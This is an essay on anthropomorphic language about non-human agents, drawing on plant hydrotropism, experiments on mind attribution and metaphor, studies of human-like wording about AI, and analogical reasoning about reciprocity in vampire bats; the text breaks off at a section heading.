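# Anthropomorphic language about agents: when human terms inform and when they mislead

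## What is claimed when a non-human agent is described in human terms

Anthropomorphic language describes something that is not a person in words ordinarily used for people. Examples include "the god is angry", "the dog is jealous", "genes are selfish", "the queen rules the hive" and "the chess program wants its knight out early". The definition does not imply that such descriptions are wrong. Most of the things described this way are agents, in the broad sense that observers describe their behaviour as pursuing goals in light of information. The speaker uses a familiar agent, the human being, to explain a less familiar one, such as a god or a gene. In this analogy, the human being is the source and the god or gene is the target.

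Complaints about the practice are nearly as old as Greek philosophy. The poet Xenophanes of Colophon, who lived in the late sixth and early fifth centuries BCE, remarked that Ethiopians say their gods are snub-nosed and black, that Thracians give theirs blue eyes and red hair, and that horses and oxen, if they had hands, would draw gods like horses and oxen. The fact that the picture varies with the worshipper doesn't show that every picture is false. Xenophanes, the first known critic of human-shaped gods, still used some human words for his own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes* recounts his description of a greatest god "not at all like mortals in body or in thought", who nevertheless perceives, and who shakes all things by thinking. In English, the word "anthropomorphism" first appeared in 1753, for the heresy of giving the Christian God a human form. Students of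 behaviour later turned the charge on people who credited animals with human thoughts, and C. Lloyd Morgan's canon, a rule against invoking a higher mental faculty where a lower one would do, made caution about this a professional habit. The charge was later extended to descriptions of machines. Ali Hasan, in *Are You Anthropomorphizing AI?* (2024), a post on the Blog of the APA, examines it as it applies to people who say that a chatbot understands them.

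### Four readings of one sentence

Biologists and journalists both write sentences like "the plant is looking for water". Dietrich, Pang and colleagues (2017) write in *Root hydrotropism is controlled via a cortex-specific growth mechanism* that hydrotropism, the growth of roots towards moisture, allows roots to "forage for water". The news story about their work was titled *How thirsty roots go in search of water* (2017). A speaker who uses such a sentence may mean any of four things, and different facts are relevant to each.

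She may mean that the plant searches in the ordinary human sense, as somebody searches for a lost key. Such a person wants the key, knows roughly what would count as finding it, and can usually feel that she wants it. John Searle, in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), says that what makes "I am thirsty" true is a conscious feeling that involves a desire to drink. By that standard, the sentence about the plant is true only if the plant has a state of that kind, and footage of roots bending cannot show by itself whether it does. The view that plants have such states is unusual but has defenders. Joulia Smortchkova, in a review of the philosopher Carrie Figdor's *Pieces of Mind*, quotes the plant biologist Trewavas, who in 2016 called the root cap "an example of plant consciousness or awareness". Smortchkova expects most readers to resist taking such words literally.

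Or the speaker may mean that some state in the plant plays the functional role of searching. A mental state's functional role is how it combines with other states to produce behaviour, whatever it is made of. In a person, the state of looking for something responds to clues, gives way to more urgent aims, and ends when the thing turns up. Whether a plant has anything comparable is partly a question for botanists. Dietrich (2018), in *Hydrotropism*, describes how roots respond to a gradient of water potential in the soil and grow towards the moister side, with the help of the hormone abscisic acid and a small number of genes. Labroots (2025) reports a complication from work at the Institute of Science and Technology Austria. Roots also respond to gravity, and this response usually prevails where there is enough water. In a drought the plant suppresses it, so moisture has more influence on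 the direction of growth. Plants engineered to lack the protein MIZ1 did not suppress it, and their roots kept growing downward.

It is hard to say how close this comes to a search. The philosopher F. Adams thinks plants respond to the here and now in a hardwired, inflexible way; Segundo-Ortin and Calvo replied to him in *Are plants cognitive?*. The MIZ1 result counts a little against one fixed reflex, since the root's response to moisture depends on how dry the plant is. But a garden sprinkler with two sensors could be built to do the same. Part of the remaining dispute has little to do with roots, because cognitive science, as Lee observes in *What is cognitive about plant cognition*, still has no consensus after several decades on how to characterise cognition. Without one, two people can agree on every fact about abscisic acid and still disagree about whether the plant has enough of the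 role to count.

A functional role is also easy to confuse with a biological function. Searle (1990), in *Consciousness, explanatory inversion, and cognitive science*, wants to replace explanations that cite mental representations nobody could ever become conscious of. He would instead give a physical cause of the behaviour and describe what the behaviour does in the organism's life, and he compares this to how evolutionary biology changed older, animistic explanations. For the root, the explanation would be that hormones and genes make it bend, and that bending gets the plant water. Both statements can be true while the functional reading is false, just as a heartbeat does something for the organism without anyone concluding that the heart is looking for anything.

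On the as-if reading, people describe the plant in human terms because doing so predicts its behaviour well, without claiming that the states they name are really there. (The best-known account of how such predictions work is Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", the strategy of predicting a thing by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.) The relevant question is then whether roots, by and large, do what something in search of water would do. Searle accepts this sort of talk, and says himself that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature and that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture. He worries that it applies too easily. A dropped stone behaves as if it wanted to reach the centre of the earth, so if behaving as if it had a mind were enough for a thing to have one, everything in the universe would have a mind.

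That is a good argument against treating as-if descriptions as discoveries of minds, but a weaker one against using them, because some help more than others. Describing the stone as having a wish adds nothing to the formula for falling bodies. But someone who has never heard of abscisic acid can work out from "looking for water" that roots are likely to turn up in a leaking drain.

Finally, the phrase may be only a livelier way of saying that roots grow into wet soil. Searle's example is "my lawn is thirsty," which he says because the lawn is short of water and he would be thirsty in its place. Such a phrase can still be false, even as a figure of speech, if it rained all night. Writers sometimes mark the figurative use with quotation marks, as in *How roots find their way to water* (2020), a news story in which lateral roots already "know" early on where the water is. Searle puts the lawn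 and the thermostat in one class because neither has any mental states. They are worth distinguishing, because an as-if description commits the writer to the further predictions that follow from it, while a vivid phrase commits the writer only to its plain paraphrase.

The differences between the readings are clearest when new facts arrive. If botanists found that the roots of some species grow regardless of moisture, every reading except the ordinary one would be hard to defend for that species, and even the ordinary one would lose its main evidence. In an actual study, Dietrich and colleagues traced the bending to a growth mechanism in the cortex, one of the root's tissues. This finding doesn't undermine the vivid phrase or the as-if description, and it adds detail about the mechanism to the functional reading. It doesn't refute the ordinary reading either, though people often talk as if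 it did, just as a complete account of the muscles in someone's arm would not show that the person had no wish to reach for the cup.

"Literal" may not mean "in the ordinary human sense". Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, points out that a planet pirouettes only metaphorically, because the meaning of "pirouette" includes dancers, whereas planets and dancers both literally rotate. If psychological verbs were only for humans, she argues, they should behave like "pirouette". They should sit low in linguists' hierarchies of meaning, occur rarely, and sound metaphorical with a non-human subject. She finds that they do not, and concludes that when a biologist reports that a neuron "prefers" one input to another, readers should by default take the verb literally and as naming the same capacity it names in people. Applied to the root, this would mean that human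 searching is one kind of searching among several, and that feelings and keys are details of the human kind.

One way to resist the ordinary reading is to hold, with the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker, that psychological words make no sense outside their proper domain, which would make that reading meaningless rather than false. Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, makes the milder claim that most such uses merely extend senses the words already had. These are possibly behaviourist senses, so that "looking for" would name only a pattern of movement. Figdor regards a view of this general kind as her strongest competitor, and in *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, a post about her book, she asks its defenders for a principled way to distinguish the human sense from the other one. That is a fair request, but her linguistic evidence can only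 show that the meaning of "search" does not rule plants out. She accepts that whether roots search remains an empirical question. Theologians were asking whether such words can be literally true of a mind very unlike ours long before biologists were, and William Alston's treatment of talk about God is the place to take up that question.

Listeners can misunderstand a human term even when the speaker means something sensible by it. One way is literalisation, which means treating every feature of a metaphor's source as a fact about its target. People who search get discouraged, remember where they looked yesterday and feel relief at the end, and a listener who literalises the claim that a root is searching attributes all of this to the root. *Against the mind package view of minds* (2020), a commentary on Figdor, identifies an assumption that may encourage this, namely that psychological properties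 come as a set, so that a thing has all of them or none. On that assumption, a plant with a preference must also have feelings, and people who find the feelings absurd reject the preference too.

Idealisation replaces a real case with a perfected one, such as a king who controls everything or an agent who never errs. An idealised root would always turn to the wetter side, but in moist ground a real root's response to gravity usually prevails. Expecting the real root to behave like the idealised one doesn't require attributing feelings to it, so someone who is careful about claims of plant consciousness can make this mistake as easily as anyone else.

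### Impression, words and belief

People conflate three things under the name "anthropomorphism": the impression that something has a mind, the words they use for it, and what they believe about it. Each can occur without the others. Hasan imagines a friend, Kareem, who has been playing with ChatGPT and says that he doesn't believe it is conscious or really understands, "but it sure seems like it does". Kareem has the impression without the belief. Hasan swears at his household appliances when they break down, in terms that imply malice, but doesn't believe they are malicious. Most people who mention a computer's memory neither believe that it has a mind nor have the impression that it does. A field biologist who is sure that her baboons bear grudges may still write "delayed aggression" because she expects referees to object to "grudge". And a philosopher could argue herself into believing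 that slime moulds have preferences without getting any impression of a mind when she looks at one.

For this reason, the number of human words on a page is poor evidence of what its author thinks. Kareem's case also shows that a person can accept a human description in one sense and reject it in another. Hasan suspects that many people who deny that a chatbot is conscious still suppose that it has states which work much as understanding does. They reject the ordinary reading of "it understands" but accept the functional one, perhaps without noticing. He thought this was a mistake about the systems of his day, partly because of reasoning errors he got ChatGPT to make in May 2024. Those errors are weak evidence about later systems, but the distinction between the two readings does not depend on them.

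### Two ways of being wrong

Someone who describes a non-human agent can attribute to it something it lacks, or overlook something it has. A gardener who thinks her fern is grieving is probably making the first error, and Descartes's followers, on the usual account, made the second about dogs. The two errors have different consequences. Hasan mainly fears that people who think a machine understands them will rely on it too much. Figdor is more concerned with lost knowledge. If biologists' reports about neurons and flies are literal, they are evidence about what preferring and deciding are, and a reader who dismisses them as figures of speech discards that evidence. She thinks the suspicion that good scientists keep lapsing into anthropomorphism reflects a human refusal to admit how much people share with other living things. Matthen does not go that far in *Plants Sense. But Only Animals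 Perceive*, but he too complains that philosophers who deny cognition to plants typically ignore what is known about plants.

People can avoid attributing minds too freely without denying that some animals have them. Searle makes fun of a pharmacology article for calling the gut a "highly intelligent organ", but he has no doubt that dogs are conscious. He thinks we can learn how a cat sees colour from the physiology of its eye, because similar causes have similar effects. He admits that he is unsure what to say about fleas.

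A person can make both errors in one sentence, so moving away from one does not necessarily bring her closer to the other. Someone who explains a bird's migration by homesickness may be giving the bird a feeling it does not have and overlooking a magnetic sense that it has and she lacks. The reviewer of Figdor's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a related objection, that Figdor's stress on likeness could hide differences between species. A capacity in another species may be fully cognitive and still differ from the human one without being a lesser version of it. People can also overlook a capacity in themselves. The same reviewer points out that biologists found echolocation in bats first, and only later had reason to think that humans can do it too.

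Many writers define anthropomorphism as the mistaken attribution of human traits. On that definition, we must find out whether a dog is jealous before we can know whether "the dog is jealous" is anthropomorphic, yet critics use the label as a reason to think the dog isn't jealous. The definition also covers only the error of wrongly attributing human traits, which makes wrongly denying them look like less of a mistake. Hasan does better by separating the description from the fault. He calls an attribution biased when it departs systematically from accuracy or from the available evidence, so a person who says a robot walks like a human may be right.

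Figdor has noticed the same short cut in how people respond to the biologists. The first objection she hears is "They don't mean it literally", though one might expect "They don't have sufficient reason". The objection about literal meaning settles the question before anyone has looked at the root or the neuron. In *1. The Problem*, the opening post of her series, she tells a commenter that calling such uses metaphorical begs the question of what the word means, if its meaning is supposed to exclude non-humans. A definition broad enough to guarantee that plants are included would be no better. If "searching for water" meant any movement that tends to end at water, plants would search by definition, but so would rain that falls on the sea.

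## What prompts people to describe things as persons, and how the description affects readers

People often describe a thing in human terms without first considering whether it has a mind. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed viewers an animation of moving geometric shapes and asked them what was happening. Waytz (2013) reports in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* that all but one of the 30 viewers described a human drama in which each shape had its own intentions, motives and feelings. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) summarise the scene in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* as one of pursuit, conflict, fear and escape. Heider argued that the film is "a chaos of juxtaposed items" when seen only as movement, and that attributing motives to the shapes turns the movements into a connected story.

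Presumably few of the viewers believed that a triangle could be frightened. Seeing purpose in the movements wasn't foolish, since somebody had planned them. But the viewers needed very few cues to see it, as the shapes had no faces, voices or limbs.

### Knowledge, prediction and company

David Hume wrote in 1757 of "a universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves", and attributed it to ignorance of causes and anxiety about the future. Waytz thinks Hume was right about the triggers but wrong to call the tendency universal, because people attribute minds to things only when something prompts them to. In 2007 he and his colleagues Nicholas Epley and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors make people more likely to do so: readily available knowledge of people, the wish to predict, and the wish for company.

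People know more about people than about anything else, and what they know about themselves comes to mind fastest, so they tend to use it when they have nothing better. Waytz cites research finding that young children in industrialised cities tend to attribute human capacities to animals until they learn some biology. Adults do something similar. When a tiger bit the entertainer Roy during his Las Vegas show in 2003, many people said that the tiger had gone crazy. The comedian Chris Rock replied that it "went tiger", which is a better explanation but requires knowing something about tigers.

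Effectance motivation is the desire to predict, understand and control one's surroundings. The wish for company could lead a lonely person to treat a cat or a radio as a companion. Both motives depend on the observer's needs, so they can make her see more of a mind in a thing even when she has learned nothing new about it.

Most of the evidence Waytz reviews concerns prediction. In 2010 he and his colleagues published five studies of computers, gadgets and robots. In one, people who reported that their computers malfunctioned more often also attributed more of a mind to them. That is only a correlation, and people who attribute a mind to their computer may also remember more of its malfunctions. In three others, participants attributed more mental states to devices that behaved unpredictably than to devices that behaved predictably. Brain regions that people use for thinking about minds were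 also more active when participants judged the unpredictable devices. In the remaining study, participants watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting what it would do. That group rated the robot as more human than the other participants did.

Other experimenters have found the same pattern. Justin Barrett and Johnson had people describe marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while people who did not control it did so significantly more often. Morewedge had participants play money games against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to think the opponent was an intentional agent rather than a mindless computer when they lost money or received an unfair share.

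Describing something in human terms also makes people feel that they understand it. Waytz and his colleagues showed people films of animated shapes, a puppy, a moving alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and told them to describe two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. The participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had humanised. The researchers measured only this feeling, and Waytz leaves open whether a chess player who thinks of the computer as a person is more likely to beat it.

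### Cheap false alarms

Barrett, following the anthropologist Stewart Guthrie, gives an evolutionary explanation for why people see agents so readily. He argues that our ancestors wasted only a little effort if they mistook a wind-blown bush for a predator, but might die if they failed to notice a real one. Natural selection would therefore favour a mind that detected too many agents. Barrett calls this mechanism a "hyperactive agency detection device" and thinks it helps to explain belief in gods.

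Suppose that running when there is no predator does a forager 1 unit of harm, and that staying put when there is one does her 99. If the probability of a predator is p, the expected harm is 1 − p from running and 99p from staying, so running is the better choice whenever p is above 1 in 100. A forager who follows this rule will rightly run from many rustles that are almost certainly the wind.

But she doesn't have to believe there is a predator. By this argument, acting as if there were one can be sensible even when there probably isn't, and she could run while correctly thinking that it was most likely the wind. A lasting belief in an agent needs further explanation, especially if looking again is easy. The argument also concerns predators rather than persons. Someone who often mistook the wind for a leopard would not, for that reason alone, think the weather was angry with them. According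 to Freire and colleagues, Lisdorf refined Barrett's account by stressing that people project intention and purpose, not merely agency, onto ambiguous events.

The experiments fit the word "hyperactive" only loosely. If people detected agents wherever anything moved, controlling the magnet should have made little difference to how they described the marbles. Waytz's view that attribution needs a trigger fits this result better. The two accounts are compatible, since natural selection could have produced a tendency that operates only when someone is uncertain. In that case, "people see minds everywhere" is an exaggeration.

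### How much an impression of mind is worth as evidence

If people get the impression of a mind whether or not one is present, the impression is weak evidence of a mind. Its strength as evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the impression if the thing has a mind divided by the probability if it doesn't. Multiplying the prior odds that the thing has a mind by this ratio gives the updated odds.

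Suppose someone gives an unfamiliar thing a 10% chance of having a mind, then watches it move like the shapes in Heider and Simmel's film. On Waytz's figures, 29 of 30 viewers, or about 97%, described mindless shapes as if they had minds. Even if everyone would describe a thing with a mind that way when it moved like the shapes, the likelihood ratio would be only 1/0.97, or about 1.03. The impression of a mind would therefore raise the probability from 10% to about 10.3%.

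The result is different when observers are deciding whether a shape in the fog is a dog or a boulder. Suppose 95% of observers get the impression of a mind from a dog and 5% get it from a boulder. The ratio is then 19, and the same 10% starting probability rises to about 68%. An impression of mind can therefore be good evidence when the mindless alternatives rarely produce it. It is weak evidence about cartoons, puppets and machines designed to seem human.

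A ratio near 1 is not evidence against a mind. People easily see feelings in triangles, so a dog owner's impression that her dog has feelings can't settle whether it does. She would be mistaken to conclude from this that the dog has none.

The experiments on prediction show another way the impression can mislead. Viewers who could earn money by predicting the robot saw more of a mind in it than other viewers did, although the money changed nothing about the robot. To the extent that an impression comes from the observer's situation, it is not evidence about the thing observed. For example, someone whose computer keeps crashing before a deadline has reason to distrust her sense that it hates her.

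### Beasts and viruses

Describing something in human terms may affect what readers think. Waytz cites studies in which human terms for the stock market made people expect its trends to continue. He suggests that these terms lead people to see the market as acting on purpose, and that people expect purposeful, skilful behaviour to continue.

The best-known experiments on metaphor and judgement are about crime. Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. The crime statistics were the same in both versions. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read about a beast mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police and prisons, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus.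 The rest mainly proposed social reforms, such as better schools. A separate group of 28 people had given similar answers about a literal beast and a literal virus. They wanted to capture the beast and then cage or kill it, and to find the source of the virus.

In a second experiment, with 253 people in the analysis, the two reports differed by a single word, and 71% of beast readers and 54% of virus readers proposed enforcement. The word alone had no such effect. When other participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without the metaphor, 64% and 65% proposed enforcement. When the metaphor opened the report, 40% of beast readers and 22% of virus readers chose to look further into the police or the prisons. When it came at the end, Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no effect. They conclude that a metaphor works by shaping how people take in the information that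 follows.

In the first experiment, only 3% of readers named the metaphor as what had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), a later series of experiments by the same two researchers, reports an effect even on people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) doubted that the experiments showed this much. The experiments had no version with a neutral word and did not measure readers' opinions beforehand. The report also contained other metaphors, such as a city whose "defense systems have weakened", which might have contributed to the effect. Steen and colleagues added a version that simply called crime a "problem", and further versions without the supporting metaphors. They ran four experiments, one in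 the Netherlands and three in the United States, and in their main analyses they found no effect of the metaphor in any of them.

Steen and colleagues did find that reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word they had read. On a scale from 0 to 2, the average preference for enforcement rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Dutch experiment and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American one. These two experiments and the next had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect of the wording reliably, so the researchers ran a fourth with 1,026. The averages in that experiment were close, at 1.10 for "problem", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.05 for "beast".

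In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky report that they replicated their earlier results, and stress that public opinion on an issue can shift as the news changes. Such shifts might explain part of the disagreement, since their original data came from 2008 to 2011 and Steen and colleagues' data from 2013 and 2014. The methods also differed. The gap between 74% and 56% came from an open question, which readers answered with their own solutions, while Steen and colleagues asked people to rank five ready-made policies. A metaphor might matter more when readers have no list of answers to choose from. That can't be the whole explanation, because Thibodeau and Boroditsky also reported effects when readers chose from a list. The dispute is still open, but a gap of 18 percentage points is probably larger than a writer should usually expect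 from one metaphor.

The experiments used metaphors of a beast and a virus, not a person, so they are relevant to describing things as persons only because they test whether readers apply conclusions about a metaphor's source to its target.

### Human wording about AI

Researchers have tested human wording more directly in descriptions of artificial intelligence, where it is very common. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found human-like wording in 74% of a year's abstracts from the ACL, a leading conference in computational linguistics, and in 88% of news articles from the same period.

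Such percentages depend on what the researchers count. Some lists of human-like expressions include "neural net" and verbs such as "collect", which would catch a large share of technical writing. Lecture slides from Stanford describe a measure called AnthroScore that doesn't use a list. It replaces the name of the system in a sentence with a blank and uses a language model to estimate how likely the blank is to be "he" or "she", and how likely it is to be "it". The score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second. A score of 0 means that a human and a non-human pronoun are equally likely, and a score of 1 means that the human one is about 2.7 times as likely. Researchers have applied AnthroScore to 601,964 papers in computer science and statistics and to 13,719 news headlines that cite such papers. The headlines score higher than the papers they cite.

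A high score shows only that a sentence treats its subject grammatically as a person. In one example from the slides, the writer denies that large language models really think, and adds that they get basic things wrong and sometimes invent things. The sentence still scores 1.9, meaning that a human pronoun is almost seven times as likely as "it".

Critics of anthropomorphic language often say that it makes people trust machines too much. Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, knew of no earlier study that tested this for descriptions of AI products. They invented eight pairs of products, including drones, legal advisers and personal assistants, and wrote a human-like and a mechanical description of each product. The human-like versions used words for thinking, communicating and acting independently, as well as biological metaphors. Each of the 954 participants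 saw the pairs with one product described in each way. Some chose the product they would sooner trust for their own use, some chose the one they thought would give better output, and some answered both questions.

Overall, the wording made almost no difference. On personal trust, participants chose the human-like description 2,544 times and the mechanical one 2,441 times, a split of 51% to 49% that could easily be chance. Some products and groups were exceptions. People aged 61 to 65 preferred the human-like descriptions, and in the first of the two studies people trusted the drones more when the description was mechanical. With so many comparisons, a few such differences would turn up by chance. The result for personal assistants is harder to attribute to chance, because participants preferred the human-like versions in both studies, even though Inie and colleagues had switched from words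 for thinking to words for acting.

Participants had to choose one product from each pair, so a description could raise or lower their trust in both products without affecting the count. Some explained their choice as the lesser of two evils. The participants also never used the products, so the study can't show whether they would have relied on them too much.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a wider range of opinions. They mention a 2025 experiment by Dorsch and Deroy that, like the one by Inie and colleagues, found no overall effect on judgements of AI products. Their own 815 participants, all in the United States, answered questions about AI before and after reading a set of articles. Of these, 718 read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in either human-like or neutral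 wording. According to one human-like passage, nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do"; the neutral version referred only to "the mechanisms behind them". The questions covered who is to blame when AI does harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

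Hou and colleagues report their results as Bayes factors, which are likelihood ratios like the one for impressions of mind, but these compare the hypothesis that the wording had an effect with the hypothesis that it had none. When they combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, the evidence favoured no effect on only seven outcomes and was inconclusive on five. There was weak evidence of an effect on the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers.

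This null result could mean only that people don't change their minds during one survey, so Hou and colleagues gave the remaining 97 participants articles about the dangers of AI. These readers came to see AI's effect on society as much less positive, with a Bayes factor of over 147,000 in favour of a change. They also became less confident in safety testing, though that result is less secure because the questions on testing differed before and after the reading and always came in the same order.

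So opinions can change in one sitting, and a text's claims mattered more than whether it used human words. This may also help explain why the crime metaphors could have an effect where these words did not. "Beast" suggests that crime should be hunted, while "think" suggests no particular answer to whether AI will replace teachers. A human word probably has the most influence when it implies a specific conclusion about the matter at hand, though nobody seems to have tested this directly.

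None of these experiments can show what years of exposure do. If Shardlow and colleagues are right about the news, readers of the neutral articles had already seen a lot of human-like wording elsewhere, so the experiments compared them with people who had seen only slightly more. Hou and colleagues accept that repeated exposure might have effects they could not detect, and that a small effect could matter across a large population.

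Hou and colleagues also tested whether reading human-like wording leads people to write it, which would help explain how it spreads. Participants described a conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after the reading. For the articles on language models, the evidence was about 18 to 1 that human-like and neutral wording had the same effect on participants' writing. But participants who had read about the dangers of AI used more human terms afterwards. The researchers call the evidence for this strong, but its Bayes factor is only 2.67, and they call a slightly larger one in the same analysis weak.

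## How an analogy with people yields predictions about an unfamiliar agent

Common vampire bats feed only on blood, and a bat that goes about 70 hours without a meal will die. When a bat fails to feed, a roost-mate often regurgitates part of its own meal for it. Gerald Wilkinson reported in *Reciprocal food sharing in the vampire bat* (1984) that sharing among wild bats depended equally on how closely they were related and on their opportunities to help each other in return. The bats became a textbook example of reciprocity. We naturally describe a hungry bat that accepts a meal as taking on a debt, which it repays on a later night.

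A biologist can say that bats "repay" each other without believing that they understand debt. If the word describes their behavior well, other things that are true of human lending may also be true of bats, and she can test whether they are.

### From a familiar case to an unfamiliar one

The researcher starts with a source, in this case human lending. She then matches its parts to the target's: the lender to the bat that gives blood, the borrower to the hungry bat, and the loan to the meal. Next she picks something that is true of lending but not yet observed in bats, and supposes that it holds for them too. People usually stop lending to someone who never pays them back, so perhaps bats stop feeding a roost-mate that never feeds them. Finally she tests the idea, because the earlier steps only give her a reason to take it seriously. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's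 *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has formulated an acceptable general rule for telling which such inferences are valid.

Benjamin Franklin reasoned in the same way about lightning in 1749. He listed twelve ways lightning resembled the "electrical fluid" he knew from the laboratory, including the colour of its light, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Metal points attracted the fluid, but Franklin did not know whether they also attracted lightning. He thought it probable given the other likenesses, and called for an experiment to find out.

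Philosophers divide the contents of an analogy into three classes. John Maynard Keynes introduced the terms in 1921, and they are now closely associated with the philosopher Mary Hesse, who wrote about analogy in science in 1966. The positive analogy consists of the known likenesses, such as Franklin's twelve, and the negative analogy of the known differences. The neutral analogy consists of whatever is true of the source but not yet known to be true or false of the target, like the attraction of points in 1749.

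New knowledge comes from the neutral analogy. Biologists already knew that bats, like lenders, give away something valuable. They can learn something new by testing whether bats also refuse to feed those that haven't repaid earlier meals. Each test moves an item into the positive or the negative analogy, so the neutral part shrinks as research goes on.

### What the word "repay" asserts about a bat

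The table sorts some features of human debt by what biologists knew about vampire bats after Wilkinson's work of 1984.

| Human debt | Vampire bats | Class |
|---|---|---|
| The lender gives up something valuable | The donor gives up part of a blood meal | Positive |
| Lender and borrower meet again | Adults that shared food often roosted together | Positive |
| A borrower may later help the lender | Unrelated captive bats fed a past donor on 4 of 6 occasions | Positive, on little evidence |
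| The two agree on an amount and a date | Bats make no such agreement | Negative |
| Courts can make the borrower pay | Bats have no courts | Negative |
| Lenders favour good payers, related or not | Not known | Neutral |
| Lenders risk little on strangers at first | Not known | Neutral |
| The repayment matches the loan | Not known | Neutral |
| Lenders cut off people who don't repay | Not known | Neutral |
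| Borrowers feel that they ought to repay | Not known | Neutral |

The list of neutral items could be much longer, because human debts sometimes carry interest, pass to a borrower's heirs or end friendships. Testing one of these in bats could take two years, and some, such as whether bats charge interest, are unlikely to justify the effort, so a biologist needs a way to decide which to test.

She should look at relations, according to the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory of 1983. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across different sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike. A bat doesn't look like a banker, but the two can be compared because each gives something to another party that may later give something back. Gentner also holds that a relation is more likely to carry over if it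 belongs to a connected system. "The lender refuses because the borrower did not repay" links lending, repayment and refusal, so it is more likely to carry over than an isolated fact, such as that many lenders work in offices.

A well-connected match can still support the wrong conclusion. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, and the planetary scientist Christopher McKay suggested by analogy that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today matches Antarctica more closely than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did. But cold makes life harder, so the ancient planet is more promising for life. Reaching that conclusion requires knowing how cold affects living things, which can't be worked out from the structure of the comparison.

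Hesse's own requirements draw on this sort of knowledge. She wanted an analogy to include observable likenesses, rest on causal relations in the source, and involve no known essential difference. These requirements are probably too strict. Franklin knew of no causal connection between his twelve likenesses and the attraction of points, yet his argument was good. And whether a difference is essential depends on the conclusion. Bats can't make agreements, which rules out the idea that they keep to a due date but hardly affects the idea that they favour past donors.

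Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry and criticises Hesse and Gentner while holding a rival theory, proposed two conditions for arguments by analogy in 2010. The first, prior association, requires a clear connection within the source between the known likenesses and the feature to be carried over. The second, potential for generalisation, requires some reason to think the same kind of connection could hold in the target, and no critical difference that would prevent it.

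To apply this to the bats, we have to ask why people repay loans. Some fear the courts, some would feel guilty, and others expect to need another loan and know they won't get one if they default. Bats have no courts, and nobody knows whether they feel guilt. But a wild vampire bat can live for up to 16 years, sometimes fails to feed, and roosts with many of the same companions, so it could well lose future meals by being a bad partner. For this to happen, bats would have to tell their partners apart and respond to how each had behaved, but they wouldn't have to understand why they did so. On this analysis, the most important item in the table is whether donors cut off partners that don't repay, because the main reason to expect repayment from bats depends on it.

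### Help received and kinship

Biologists had a simpler explanation for much of the sharing in the wild, which was kinship. Natural selection can favour feeding relatives, even if they never feed the donor in return, because they share many of the donor's genes. Of the 110 donations that Wilkinson observed in the wild, 77 were from mothers to their young. In the 21 other cases where he knew both how the bats were related and how often they roosted together, 16 involved close relatives and only one involved unrelated bats. Critics suggested that kinship explained all the sharing, and that bats which fed non-relatives either mistook them for relatives or fed everybody in the group. Others suggested that hungry bats pestered their companions into feeding them.

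Carter and Wilkinson (2013), in *Food sharing in vampire bats*, tested these possibilities in a captive colony where relatives and non-relatives had lived together for years. Over two years they removed 20 bats, one at a time, kept each without food for a day, then returned it to its fed companions and filmed them for two hours. They estimated the size of a donation from how long one bat licked another's mouth, which closely tracked the weight the hungry bat gained.

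The amount of food a bat had received from a partner was the best predictor of how much it gave that partner, and 8.5 times as important as relatedness. Of the pairs that shared food, 64% were unrelated, close to the 67% expected if the bats ignored kinship. Donors started the sharing more often than recipients did, which is evidence against the idea that bats gave food because recipients pestered them.

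In a review published later that year, *Does food sharing in vampire bats demonstrate reciprocity?*, the same two researchers repeated the analysis with better genetic data. They reported standardised coefficients, which give the change in food donated, in standard deviations, when one predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The coefficient was 0.32 for help received, 0.20 for grooming received from the partner, and 0.07 for kinship. The kinship result could easily have been due to chance.

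These results are evidence that "lenders favour good payers, related or not" belongs in the positive analogy, with two reservations. First, all the bats in the colony knew each other well, while wild bats may form most of their bonds with relatives, so kinship could matter much more in the wild. Second, "help received" was an average over the whole study, so it included donations that came after the ones it was used to predict, which the donor could not have been repaying. The researchers therefore tested whether the size of a donation depended on what the donor had most recently received from that partner. The correlation was 0.28, or about 8% of the variation, and it appeared only after they had allowed for how much food the hungry bat received in total that night.

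### How strangers become partners

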